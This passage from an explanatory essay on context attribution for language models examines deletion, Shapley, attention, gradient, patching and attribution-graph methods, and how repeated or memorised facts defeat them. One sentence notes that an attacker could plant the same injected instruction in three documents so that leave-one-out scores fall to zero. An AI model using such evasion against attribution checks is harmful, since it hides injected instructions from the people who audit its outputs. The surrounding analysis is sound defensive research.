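Hall's distinction supports part of this reply. The substitute weights show that the output didn't depend on the original weights, but they don't show how the network produced it with those weights. Similarly, Suzy's throw broke the bottle even though a different throw could also have broken it.

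A better reason for caution is that a head can give a token a large weight and still pass on little from it, because the numbers that represent the token's information may be close to zero. Another is that information gets mixed as it moves through the layers. Note B comes after note A, so the model can copy the time from note A into its representation of note B. A head that attends to note B while writing the answer may then be passing on information from note A. A method called attention rollout follows such indirect routes by multiplying the weights from successive layers, but it assumes that each layer mixes information linearly.

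In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) got useful scores from attention by learning which heads to rely on. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient and scores a segment by the weighted sum of the attention it receives. They chose the coefficients by running 32 random deletions on each of 2,000 examples and fitting the scores to the results. This took 64,000 runs but had to be done only once. Scoring a new response then took less than half as long as a single run of the model. On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 predicted the effects of deletions about as well as methods that run many deletions for every response. Averaging the heads instead worked poorly on Phi-3.5-mini.

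AT2 uses the network's internal state, but it is still judged by how well its scores reflect the response's dependence on each part of the prompt. It might score note A higher than note B, but neither its training nor its evaluation would show whether the model had copied from note A.

### Gradients and relevance

Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's representation, and computing them takes only one backward pass. Their drawback is saturation, where a small change to any part of the evidence for an answer has almost no effect when there is already plenty of that evidence.

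Integrated Gradients tries to avoid this by adding up the gradients on the way from a baseline, such as a prompt of blank tokens, to the real prompt:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

where x is the real input, x′ is the baseline and f is the output.

A simplified version of the meeting examples shows what this achieves. Let a and b increase from 0 to 1 as notes A and B go from absent to fully present. Suppose the probability of "3 pm" is 0.05 + 0.90(a + b − ab) in the repeated-fact case and 0.05 + 0.90ab in the two-part case. These formulas match the earlier table when each note is either absent or fully present.

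| Score for note A | Repeated-fact case | Two-part case |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the full prompt | 0 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Here the gradients equal the leave-one-out scores and the integrated gradients equal the Shapley values, so both methods give the same scores as the first two accounts, even though they use the network's internals. In a real network, notes A and B could get different integrated gradients, but the difference would depend partly on the baseline. Bau Lab warns that changing the baseline can change the scores dramatically.

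Relevance propagation comes closer to production. It starts with the output's score and divides it among the parts of the last layer. It then divides each part's share among the parts that fed it, and so on back to the prompt. If a neuron receives an input of 7 from note A and 3 from note B, note A gets 70% of that neuron's relevance, even if the 3 from note B would have been enough to activate the neuron.

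*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) describes a conservation law for the method, in which total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This resembles theories in which a cause transfers a conserved quantity, such as energy, to its effect. Unlike energy, however, relevance is conserved because researchers chose rules that conserve it. Attention and some other operations aren't simple sums, so they need special rules, and different rules can divide the relevance differently. Mueller finds the transfer theory appealing for neural networks but leaves open what the conserved quantity would be in a transformer, the design behind current language models.

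Long prompts also limit how finely researchers can trace relevance. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studied failures on realistic benchmarks, including one for AI agents where the input averaged 12,374 tokens. Tracing every neuron in a single pass is often infeasible at that length, so the study traced relevance between whole hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer.

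### Changing the network while it runs

Other methods change the computation instead of only measuring it. *AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) leaves the prompt intact and reduces the attention to one token by multiplying its attention scores by 0.1 in every head of every layer, before the network converts the scores into weights. It then measures how much worse the model predicts the original continuation. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", the model's prediction error for "fries" was 1.72, and suppressing "burgers" had the largest effect of any token.

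AtMan has the same trouble with backups as deletion does. Deiseroth and colleagues write that suppressing one token would often fail when the input contains redundant information, which is common in images. They therefore suppress a token together with all tokens that have similar representations. For the meeting notes, this might correctly identify A and B as a pair, but it would not distinguish between them.

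Activation patching transfers part of the computation from one prompt to another. Mueller illustrates it with the prompts "The manager" and "The managers", which call for "is" and "are":

1. Run "The managers" and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
2. Run "The manager" and record how strongly the model prefers "is" to "are".
3. Run "The manager" again, replacing that component's activation with the saved one.
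4. Measure how far the preference shifts towards "are".

A large shift shows that the component carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers can map a route from a word to the response by patching longer and longer chains of components. The method needs a second prompt that differs in the right way and another run for each component. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approach that uses less computation. It traces the flow of information in one forward and one backward pass and needs no second prompt.

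### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps the steps between a prompt and a response. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic's interpretability team published in 2025, builds such graphs by replacing the network's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with a more interpretable substitute. MLPs process each token's information separately, while attention moves information between tokens. According to its PyPI page, *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, computes the direct effect of each input token and each active feature on every other feature and on the output. It also includes nodes for the error, the part of the original computation that the substitute fails to reproduce. Users can then change a feature and check whether the output changes as the graph implies.

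In the repeated-fact case, a graph might show a strong path from note A to "3 pm" and a weak one from note B. That would be evidence about how the original network produced its answer, provided the substitute worked the same way on this prompt.

The graph would not explain why the model used note A. According to rakaar's summary in *Paper of the Day*, the method freezes the attention patterns at their values on the prompt, which makes the remaining interactions linear and easier to trace. A head's attention to note A instead of note B is therefore an assumption of the graph. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by explaining attention patterns in terms of the features that produce them and adding the results to the graphs.

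### From influential sentences to influential components

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, combine deletion with a study of the network's internals. They first delete each sentence in turn and compare the model's predictions with and without it. Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities P and Q with their average M:

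JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The result is 0 bits when P and Q are identical and at most 1 bit. Li and colleagues add up the divergences for all the tokens in the response and select the sentence with the highest total.

They tested the method on four Qwen2 and Gemma2 models with about 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using three question-answering datasets. The longest contexts averaged 93.6 sentences. The method picked the sentence marked as the correct source about 10.7% more accurately on average than earlier methods, and it was up to three times faster. The accuracy comparison is weaker evidence about causes than it appears, because people marked the sentences that support the answer, and a model may have used others.

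Li and colleagues then deleted the top sentence again and compared the outputs of each attention head and MLP. The heads that changed most were mainly in the higher layers. Disabling the ten highest-ranked heads changed responses by an average divergence of 2.23, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The random figure varied by ±0.76, so some random choices may have mattered just as much. In another test, they weakened five high-ranking heads and MLPs whenever these seemed to push the answer in the wrong direction. The rate at which Qwen2-7B contradicted information in its context fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, or by about ten answers out of 200. Weakening random components instead gave a rate of 12.7%.

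Once deletion has shown that a sentence matters, the study provides evidence about where the model processes it. It can't help with repeated facts, because deletion would miss them. If "3 pm" is treated as a single token with one alternative, notes A and B each score 0.71 bits in the two-part case and 0 in the repeated-fact case. Li and colleagues take very low scores for every sentence to mean that the model answered from its training or that the documents were irrelevant, but that would be wrong in the repeated-fact case.

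### Matryoshka attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, rank a network's components by learning which ones to keep. The method uses pairs of prompts that call for different answers and repeats four steps:

1. Choose at random how many components, k, to keep.
2. Use the current scores to give each component a weight α between 0 and 1, so that the weights add up to k.
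3. Run the first prompt, setting each component to α times its normal activation plus (1 − α) times its activation on the second prompt.
4. Adjust the scores so that the network does better at giving the first prompt's answer.

Because k keeps changing, the method learns sets of every size at once, with each smaller set inside the larger ones. It scored 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four models and tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The next best entry scored 1.95.

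The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the activations of the rest with those from the second prompt, and measures how much of the network's preference for the right answer remains. The score can exceed 1 because a subset of components can produce a stronger preference for the right answer than the whole network does. So 5.6 is a large improvement at finding components that push towards an answer, but it doesn't mean the method describes the original computation nearly three times as accurately. Arora and colleagues point out that the score favours large sets, and add a measure that rewards small sets which preserve the answer. Integrated Gradients did slightly better on that measure for some types of component.

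Matryoshka attribution finds sets of components that are sufficient for an answer, so it is closer to the third account than to production. If two heads each carry the meeting time, a ranking that keeps either one could do well. The method also learns one ranking from a whole dataset, but the question about notes A and B concerns a single response.

### Why tracing methods disagree

These methods often disagree, which suggests that they don't all reveal the process that produced a response. *ICE* (2026) tested gradients and attention on seven models in six languages. On a measure of faithfulness, gradients outscored attention by 73.4% to 59.6% for one model in French, but attention was slightly ahead for another model in German, at 82.7% to 80.4%. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods agreed with theirs about attention heads but disagreed about MLPs.

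Attention and the effects of deletion can also diverge. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measured how closely each of them matched across different models given the same yes-or-no questions about a passage. When the researchers switched from deleting sentences to deleting single words, agreement between models on the effects of deletion fell from 0.451 to 0.168, while agreement on attention barely changed.

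Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. A gradient describes sensitivity to a small change and an attention weight describes one step in moving information, so they can differ and both be correct. But this still leaves a user with several scores and no reason to treat any of them as the measure of what produced the response.

### Unnatural states and backup components

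Intervening on a network can put it into a state that no prompt would produce. Mueller repeats an example from the researcher Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Replacing each activation with its average moves the pair to the centre of the circle, where it would never be in normal use, so the network's reaction may be poor evidence of how it usually works. Patching reduces this problem by taking replacement activations from a real prompt, but the combination of activations from two prompts may still be new to the network.

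Networks can also compensate for damage. Researchers have found backup heads that become active when another head is disabled, and later layers that make up for the loss of an earlier one. This is preemption inside the network. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the component that was acting and miss the backup, but if the backup replaces all of the lost effect, ablation misses both.

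A researcher can prevent the backup from starting by holding the later components at their original activations while disabling the earlier one. She can also disable components in combination, though the number of combinations grows quickly. Mueller adds that nobody has yet shown that the components of a large language model exhibit true overdetermination, where several act at once and any one would be enough. Usually each component adds something measurable, which makes it easier to find.

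### Paths that make no difference

Even if researchers trace a path correctly, the response may not depend on the path's starting point. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, every link in an attribution graph can be real even though removing the starting point would leave the response unchanged. Researchers therefore need to test a path from end to end before claiming that the response depends on the starting point.

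Critics can go further and ask why production without dependence matters. If the user can delete note A and still get "3 pm", asking whether the model read it may seem pointless. Hall himself keeps dependence as a kind of causation, partly because of its role in explanation and decisions. Mueller thinks counterfactual tests are still the most practical basis for interpretability, because researchers have complete control over the network.

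A defender of tracing can answer that production matters for some purposes. A company that wants to pay the writer whose note the model used would pay only the writer of note A, whereas Shapley values would divide the money equally. Knowing which note produced the answer may also help predict what the model will do on other prompts. A model that always copies from the first note will make a mistake when that note is wrong, even if it has answered correctly every time the notes agreed.

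### What would decide between notes A and B

A tracing method would need to remove one note's contribution without letting the other compensate in order to tell which note the model used. A researcher could record everything that passes from each note to the answer in the original run. She could then remove what came from note A while holding what came from note B at its recorded value, and then do the reverse.

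| "3 pm" survives without A's contribution | "3 pm" survives without B's contribution | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The time came from note A |
| Yes | No | The time came from note B |
| Yes | Yes | Each note supplied enough by itself |
| No | No | The model needed what it took from both |

Halpern treats the two rocks this way, holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Hall considers a similar test of whether each step would have depended on the one before if certain backup events had not occurred. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) also describes tests that leave a chosen set of variables undisturbed.

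In a language model, the researcher would also have to freeze the attention weights. They add up to 1, so removing note A would otherwise increase the weight on note B. She would also have to check whether the representation of note B already contained the time from note A, since the model processes note A first.

Reading an answer's source from the model's activations is easier but gives weaker evidence. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal states whether an answer came from the prompt or from training. When either source alone was sufficient, the probes attributed 87.1% of answers to the prompt. When the prompt contained only an irrelevant passage, they attributed 92% to training, so they weren't just detecting that a passage was present. But they performed worse when the answer's exact words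 appeared in an unrelated passage, and their predictions rely only on an association until someone confirms them by intervening.

Any method should first work on networks where researchers already know the answer. Mueller proposes building small models that have preemption and overdetermination by design. For the meeting notes, researchers could train one network to copy the time from the first note and another to copy it from the last. Both would answer "3 pm" after any deletion that leaves a note in place, and a tracing method would have to tell them apart.

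It should also predict something about the original model that the deletions didn't show. If the time came from note A, changing that note to "4 pm" and leaving note B alone should often change the answer to "4 pm". A failed prediction wouldn't be decisive, because a model may handle conflicting notes differently from notes that agree. Success across many prompts would be good evidence that the method had found the note the model was using.

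## How repeated and already known information affects attribution

If two notes in a prompt state the meeting time, the model could have taken it from either one. If the model also learned the time in training, it could have answered without using either note. In both cases, a segment's information is also available elsewhere, and researchers disagree about whether the segment should still get credit for the response.

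### How often documents repeat a fact

*One Fact, Many Places* measures repetition in two sets of questions for testing models on long documents with text, charts and tables. One question, about voter surveys, asks for the largest percentage who thought a campaign was dirtier than earlier ones. The set lists a chart on page 7 as the source of the answer, 92%, but the figure also appears in the text on that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

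The study counts a location as a strict copy if it states the same value for the same thing and is enough by itself to establish the fact, so "about a third" is not a strict copy of "33%". In a sample of 154 questions from the first collection, 19.5% had a strict copy outside the listed source. When this sample was pooled with an earlier one, the rate was 54% for financial reports, which give the same figures in several statements, and 4% for tutorial slides. In the second collection, where a search tool supplies 15 candidate passages and images for each question, 28% of questions had an unlisted candidate that was enough to establish a required fact.

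These rates are probably too low. Anthropic's model Claude annotated the questions, and two people then checked 60 of them. Both found copies in 4 of the 30 questions that Claude had labelled as having none. Correcting for such misses raises both rates to about a third, though a correction based on so few questions is rough.

### Masking one copy or all of them

To find out how copies affect ablation, the researchers selected 56 facts with a copy on another page and 98 controls, whose key words or numbers appeared only in the listed source. They gave each model six pages, including the source and any copy, and asked the question. They then repeated the question with a grey box over the source, and again with boxes over the source and every known copy. One of the four models read only text, so they replaced the hidden lines with a marker for that model.

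The percentages below are shares of the answers that were correct with nothing masked.

| Model | Still correct with the source masked | Still correct with every copy masked | Correct with the source masked, wrong with every copy masked | Controls still correct with the source masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% | 20.4% |
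| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 11.4% |

For 41–56% of the correct answers, hiding the listed source changed nothing, but hiding every copy made the answer wrong. The model therefore used the document for these answers even though it didn't need the listed source, which someone who ran only the first test could miss. Hiding the same area of unrelated text changed only 3.7–10.1% of answers, so the amount of hidden text doesn't explain the result.

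The samples are small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and every prompt contained a copy by design. The masking also failed a check the researchers had set in advance. After excluding questions the model could answer with no document, they required that no more than 20% of controls stay correct with the source masked, but InternVL3 reached 20.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol 28.4%. In most of these cases the fact was still on the pages, for instance in a picture. Such answers stay correct under both kinds of masking, so they would make the 41–56% too low.

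The mistake can lead a system to withhold correct answers. EVICT, a 2026 method for deciding when a model should decline to answer, masks the region that the model cites and withholds the answer if masking doesn't change it. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the listed source, this test would withhold 86.2% of its correct answers to questions with repeated information. Masking can also bias attribution benchmarks. DocAttriBench, which uses masking to choose its reference regions, kept 68% of the eligible questions without repeated information but only 37% of those with it, so a method could do well on the benchmark without handling repetition.

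### Three questions about a repeated fact

*One Fact, Many Places* separates three questions that a masking experiment can easily confuse:

- **Is this region necessary?** Masking it alone gives the answer, which is what a leave-one-out score measures.
- **Does the answer depend on the fact?** Masking every copy together gives the answer. If the response disappears, the copies contain a necessary set.
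- **Which copy did the model read?** No combination of deletions can settle this, and a researcher has to trace the computation inside the network.

In the repeated-fact case, neither note A nor note B is necessary, but the response depends on the time they both state. These answers are compatible, so much of the disagreement between the accounts comes from using the word "contributed" for all three questions.

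Finding a necessary set by trying every combination of segments takes too many runs, but a search for text with the same meaning can narrow down the candidates. The researchers automated this with Qwen2.5-VL:

1. Show the model the source and have it write down the fact and its key words or numbers.
2. Collect other blocks of text that contain those words or seem relevant to the fact.
3. Ask the model whether each block, by itself, states the same fact.
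4. Mask the source and all the blocks that pass.

On the six-page prompts, this reduced the share of answers that survived from 76–86% to 32–38%. Masking every block annotated as containing a copy reduced it to 20–24%. Masking every block that contained a matching word or number removed the answers at least as well, but it hid three times as much text, most of it unrelated to the fact. The automatic search is less reliable on whole documents, where it found only about 55% of the pages with copies.

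### How scores divide among copies

Averaging methods give some credit to every copy of a fact, so each copy gets less. The researchers ran ContextCite on the text-only model with 128 random deletions per question. The source's average score was 32.8 when only the source contained the fact and 10.1 when there were copies. All the copies together, including the source, scored 30.6. Each question's best-ranked source block had an average rank of 2.7 without copies and 13 with them. Individual rankings changed considerably between 64 and 128 deletions, so only the averages are informative.

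The total is about right, but a user who reads only the three highest-scoring passages could miss every copy of the fact the answer depended on. She could avoid this by grouping the copies before scoring them.

TracLLM, a method for long prompts, doesn't divide credit among segments, so their scores don't add up to a total. As Trinh and colleagues describe it, a segment's score is the larger of the rise in the response's log-probability when only that segment is present and twice its leave-one-out score. Notes A and B each score 2.94 in the repeated-fact case, where either is enough by itself, and 5.89 in the two-part case, where both are necessary. A segment that is sufficient alone therefore still gets credit when other segments repeat it. This matters for prompt injection, because an attacker could plant the same instruction in three documents and bring all three leave-one-out scores down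 to zero.

The same problem arises when AI agents work together, since one agent's message becomes part of another's prompt. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of three agents that all produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leave-one-out gives each agent 0, and the Shapley value gives each 14/3. The paper's method avoids rerunning the agents by having a language model read the record of one run and work out which statements supported the result. An agent that only rewrites another agent's evidence gets no credit if the result also drew directly on the original.

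A language model that assigns credit by reading the record can also miss repetition. In one medical case, two agents identified a likely skin infection, but the model detected only one of the diagnoses, so the other agent received no credit for its diagnosis.

### Scoring only what the rest of the prompt lacks

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repeated information should never get extra credit. Suppose someone asks the way to a café. Person A says to walk two blocks and turn left, person B repeats this, and person C says to take the second right. The walker turns left. Sengupta and colleagues say an explanation of the turn should mainly credit A, because B added nothing new.

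Their method, RISE, gives each segment a score based on

Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ ; T | all the other segments)

where Cᵢ is segment i and T is the model's next-token prediction. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Cᵢ would reduce the uncertainty about T for someone who already knew the other segments. RISE then divides each Δᵢ by the sum of them all.

This formula doesn't give the intended result for the café, because A and B add nothing to each other. Two exact duplicates both score zero, according to a corollary in the same paper, so A gets no more credit than B. Crediting A over B would require an additional rule, such as preferring whoever spoke first.

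The corollary also conflicts with another of the paper's results, that adding a redundant segment leaves the other scores unchanged. If only A gives directions, A's score is positive, but it falls to zero once B repeats them.

RISE scores also depend on which other prompts a researcher chooses to consider, because mutual information describes how things vary together. If the meeting time varies from prompt to prompt and notes A and B always agree, both notes have a Δ of 0 and get no credit. If instead the time is always 3 pm and a coin flip decides whether each note is present, each note has a Δ of about 0.36 bits and gets half the credit, assuming "3 pm" is a single token with one alternative. The result is the same for the two-part case.

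The experiments don't show that RISE improves on simpler methods. Sengupta and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with reading-comprehension questions. In one comparison, RISE and leave-one-out had identical results on both measures, including the variation between examples. Another comparison measured how far each method spread credit over duplicated instructions, where lower is better. Attention weights scored 0.29, RISE 0.50 and a deletion-based method 0.73, so attention did best on the problem RISE was designed to solve. A separate breakdown in the paper reports much better scores for RISE, between 0.06 and 0.10.

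### When the model already knows the answer

The information in a segment may also be in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers call this in-weight knowledge. It acts like a second copy of the information, but deleting text from the prompt does not remove it.

Suppose the assistant learned in training that this meeting always starts at 3 pm, and gives that answer with probability 0.95 whichever notes are present. The leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and Banzhaf values of notes A and B are then all 0. The empty set of notes is sufficient, and no set is necessary. TracLLM doesn't help either, because adding a note to an empty prompt no longer raises the probability. Only the tracing account leaves open whether a note contributed.

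To study how already known information affects attribution, Trinh and colleagues controlled what the models knew. They fine-tuned three open models on a collection of cybersecurity documents and compared each model before and after. With no documents in the prompt, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%. For each of 1,987 questions, they then built a prompt with six passages, three from the fine-tuning collection and three from documents left out of it.

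Trinh and colleagues applied four attribution methods to these prompts. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM measure changes in the response's probability, while TokenShapley compares the network's internal representations of the response with those of the passages. They argue that if a passage contributes through the knowledge it carries, its rank should stay the same after the model learns that knowledge. They measured how well the rankings before and after learning agreed, using a score that gives the top ranks the most weight and equals 1 for identical rankings.

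| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33 on this scale, so some of the rankings had almost nothing in common. It is less clear that the new knowledge caused the disagreement, because fine-tuning changes a model in other ways and some attribution methods give unstable rankings even on an unchanged model. Testing a model fine-tuned on unrelated documents would show how much of the disagreement has other causes.

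After fine-tuning, the three methods that measure the response's probability tended to give lower scores, as expected, while TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly.

The six passages also overlapped before any fine-tuning. On the original Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three passages recovered all of the accuracy gain from the full six. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, so the other three could supply more than half of it.

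Trinh and colleagues also adapted each method to label passages by source. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for instance, a passage with more than an equal share of the total score counted as new information from the prompt, and any other passage as something the model already knew. The best result was 0.52, where guessing would give 0.50. This test is hard for methods that delete text because it used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages, so deleting one would probably have had little effect. A passage from outside the training documents could also get a low score because it wasn't useful.

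### Reading the source from the model's activations

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* looks inside a model for signs of where its answer came from. The researchers chose names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether the model could supply each name without seeing the passage. They removed the names it could supply, so that it had to recall them, and left in the rest, so that it had to read them. To distinguish recalling from reading, they then trained probes on the model's activations as it answered.

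On new Wikipedia examples from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probes scored up to 0.96 out of 1. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65–0.68, so differences in wording explain part of this result but not most of it. The probes were also at least 92% accurate on two other sets of questions without further training.

When a model could answer from either memory or the passage, the probes attributed 87.1% of its answers to the passage. If that is right, models usually take the answer from the passage even when they could have recalled it, and deleting the passage would often leave the answer unchanged. This would be a case of preemption, in which the passage produces the answer and memory is the backup.

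However, nobody has an independent record of where those answers came from. The probes learned from examples with only one available source, and they may work less well when there are two. When the answer's exact words appeared in an unrelated passage, the simpler probe's accuracy fell to 72%, and a more complex probe did little better than chance.

The probes' attributions predicted the models' mistakes. When the answer had to come from the model's memory but the prompt contained an irrelevant passage, errors were up to 70% more common if the probe attributed the answer to the passage. When the answer had to come from the passage, errors were about 30% more common if the probe attributed the answer to memory.

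### Whether a low score is an error

Trinh and colleagues consider it a failure when a passage that supports the answer gets a low score because the model already knew the fact. Someone checking the answer needs that passage as evidence, but a system that discards low-scoring passages would remove it. SelfCite, a method for training models to cite sources, rewards a model for citing text whose removal affects its answer, so it might teach the model to leave out good sources for facts it already knows.

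A defender of these methods can reply that the low score correctly predicts that deleting the passage won't change the answer. Trinh and colleagues themselves describe an attribution score as a property of the prompt and the model together, so it should change when the model learns something. A passage can help someone check an answer whether or not the model used it, and a search for supporting text could find that passage without any claim about causes.

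The reply is right about what deletion shows, but many users would take a low score to mean the model ignored the passage, and the 87.1% figure suggests that this is often false. The difference matters if the passage contains an error, because a model that takes its answer from the passage instead of its memory may repeat the error, even though the passage scored close to zero when it was correct.

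One extra run, with all the documents removed, makes low scores easier to interpret.

| Response after deleting one segment | Response after deleting all the documents | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes unlikely | Becomes unlikely | The response depended on that segment |
| Stays likely | Becomes unlikely | Other segments were enough without it |
| Stays likely | Stays likely | The model could give the response without the documents |

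When the fact is repeated, note A and the parking note both belong in the second row. Deleting each of them together with note B would tell them apart. If the model already knows the time, both notes belong in the third row, and no further deletion can separate them. The user would then have to trace the computation, or change the time in note A and see whether the answer changes too.

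## What removing part of a prompt means

A user who wants to know whether note A affected the answer "3 pm" can delete the note or change its time to 4 pm. These are different experiments, and they can give different results. Every removal-based score compares the real prompt with some other prompt. For a segment s, the general form is

log p(R | prompt with s) − log p(R | prompt with s′ in place of s)

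where R is the original response. The leave-one-out score is the case in which s′ is empty. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that the replacement defines what the real input is being compared with, although researchers often present importance scores without mentioning any comparison.

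### Six replacements for one instruction

Suppose a prompt contains the instruction "Answer in French" and the model responds in French. A researcher could replace the instruction in at least six ways.

| What takes the instruction's place | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | What the instruction did compared with silence |
| A placeholder, such as "…" or a mask token | What it did compared with a visible gap |
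| A neutral sentence, "Answer the question" | What naming a language did |
| A paraphrase, "Please reply in French" | Whether the exact wording mattered |
| A contrasting instruction, "Answer in German" | Why the response is in French and not German |
| The same words, hidden from the model's attention | What the model took from the words, with the prompt's length unchanged |

Some invented numbers show how far two of these can differ. The table gives the probability that the response is in French.

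| Instruction | Question written in English | Question written in French |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer in French" | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| None | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| "Answer in German" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

When the question is in English, deletion and replacement both give the instruction a score of 0.97 (in plain probability). When the question is in French, replacement still gives 0.97, but deletion gives 0.02 because the model would have used French even without the instruction.

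The 0.97 for a French question measures the difference between two instructions, because "Answer in German" also affects the response. The score would be high even if the model had ignored "Answer in French" completely. Similarly, changing note A to say 4 pm removes the old time but may also create a conflict with note B.

### Why P and not Q

One of the main findings Miller lists in his survey is that when people ask why an event P happened, they are asking why it happened instead of some other event Q, which he calls the foil. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2005 that causal claims also have this form, with a contrast for the cause as well as for the effect. On that view, "the instruction caused the French response" is incomplete. It could mean that "Answer in French" rather than "Answer in German" caused a French response rather than a German one, or that the instruction rather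 than no instruction caused a French response rather than an English one.

*CELL your Model* (2024) searches for explanations of this kind by editing a prompt until the model's response differs in a way the user has specified, such as by contradicting the original response. In one example, a prompt about right-wing conservatism led a model to say that political trends are complex. When "right-wing" was deleted, the model gave the opposite answer. In another, a model gave an informative answer about the most important part of its job but not about the worst part. Both edits leave a question that someone might really ask.

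Explaining a response also requires choosing a foil for it. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* compares a wrong token with a foil that would have led to a better continuation. The researchers look for this foil among the model's ten most probable tokens, then among those of a stronger model from the same family, and choose one by hand if both searches fail. Users often don't state the foil, and *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) studies how people and language models infer it from the question.

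### When the altered prompt is broken

Deleting words can leave text unlike anything in the model's training data. The response may then change because the prompt is unusual rather than because it lacks the information in the deleted words.

Conversely, a model can keep its answer when almost every word of a question is removed. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question for as long as the model gave the same answer. One question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model still answered correctly when only the word "did" remained, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In three tasks, the shortened texts averaged about two words. People scored 31.7 on the shortened reading-comprehension questions, compared with 80.6 on the originals.

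A confident answer to a question with words deleted therefore doesn't show that the remaining words contain enough information. But the deleted words' low scores can still be correct. In one example, the first word deleted was "Broncos", from a question about where that team practised, and the model's answer stayed the same. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the model rather than the method, since the low score correctly shows that the model made little use of "Broncos". They were more worried by how much the scores changed between deletions. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they deleted one supposedly unimportant word.

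Hase and colleagues argue that broken inputs are a problem because people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike its training data, a model's output also depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. Earlier researchers had given a different reason, which was that nobody can tell whether a model's performance drops because information is missing or because the input is strange. Hase and colleagues reply that for a model that has already been trained, there is no ambiguity, because the replacement changed the prediction.

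They illustrate this with a classifier that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To score a word, a researcher replaces it with a mask token and compares the two outputs. The classifier never saw a mask token while learning the task, so every word's score depends partly on an output that the task's training data did not determine.

To compare replacements, Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, lost. Accuracy fell least with two methods, hiding tokens from attention and replacing them with a mask token. The better of these two beat the next best method by up to 5.5 percentage points. Averaging the model's predictions over plausible substitute words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. They treat lost accuracy as a sign of a less natural input, but that is doubtful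 for substitute words, because a plausible word can change a sentence's meaning.

They also trained models on inputs with most of the tokens removed. This lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.7 points, raised it on damaged inputs by up to 22.9 points, and almost erased the differences between replacements. Retraining is a good solution for building a classifier, but it doesn't help explain a response from an existing language model, because the retrained model is a different model.

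### Replacement methods on recent models

*ICE* tested how much the choice matters on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They then checked how often the chosen tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. A method that chose at random would win about half the time. These are some of the results for attention weights:

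| Model and task | Wins with deletion | Wins with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, same task | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

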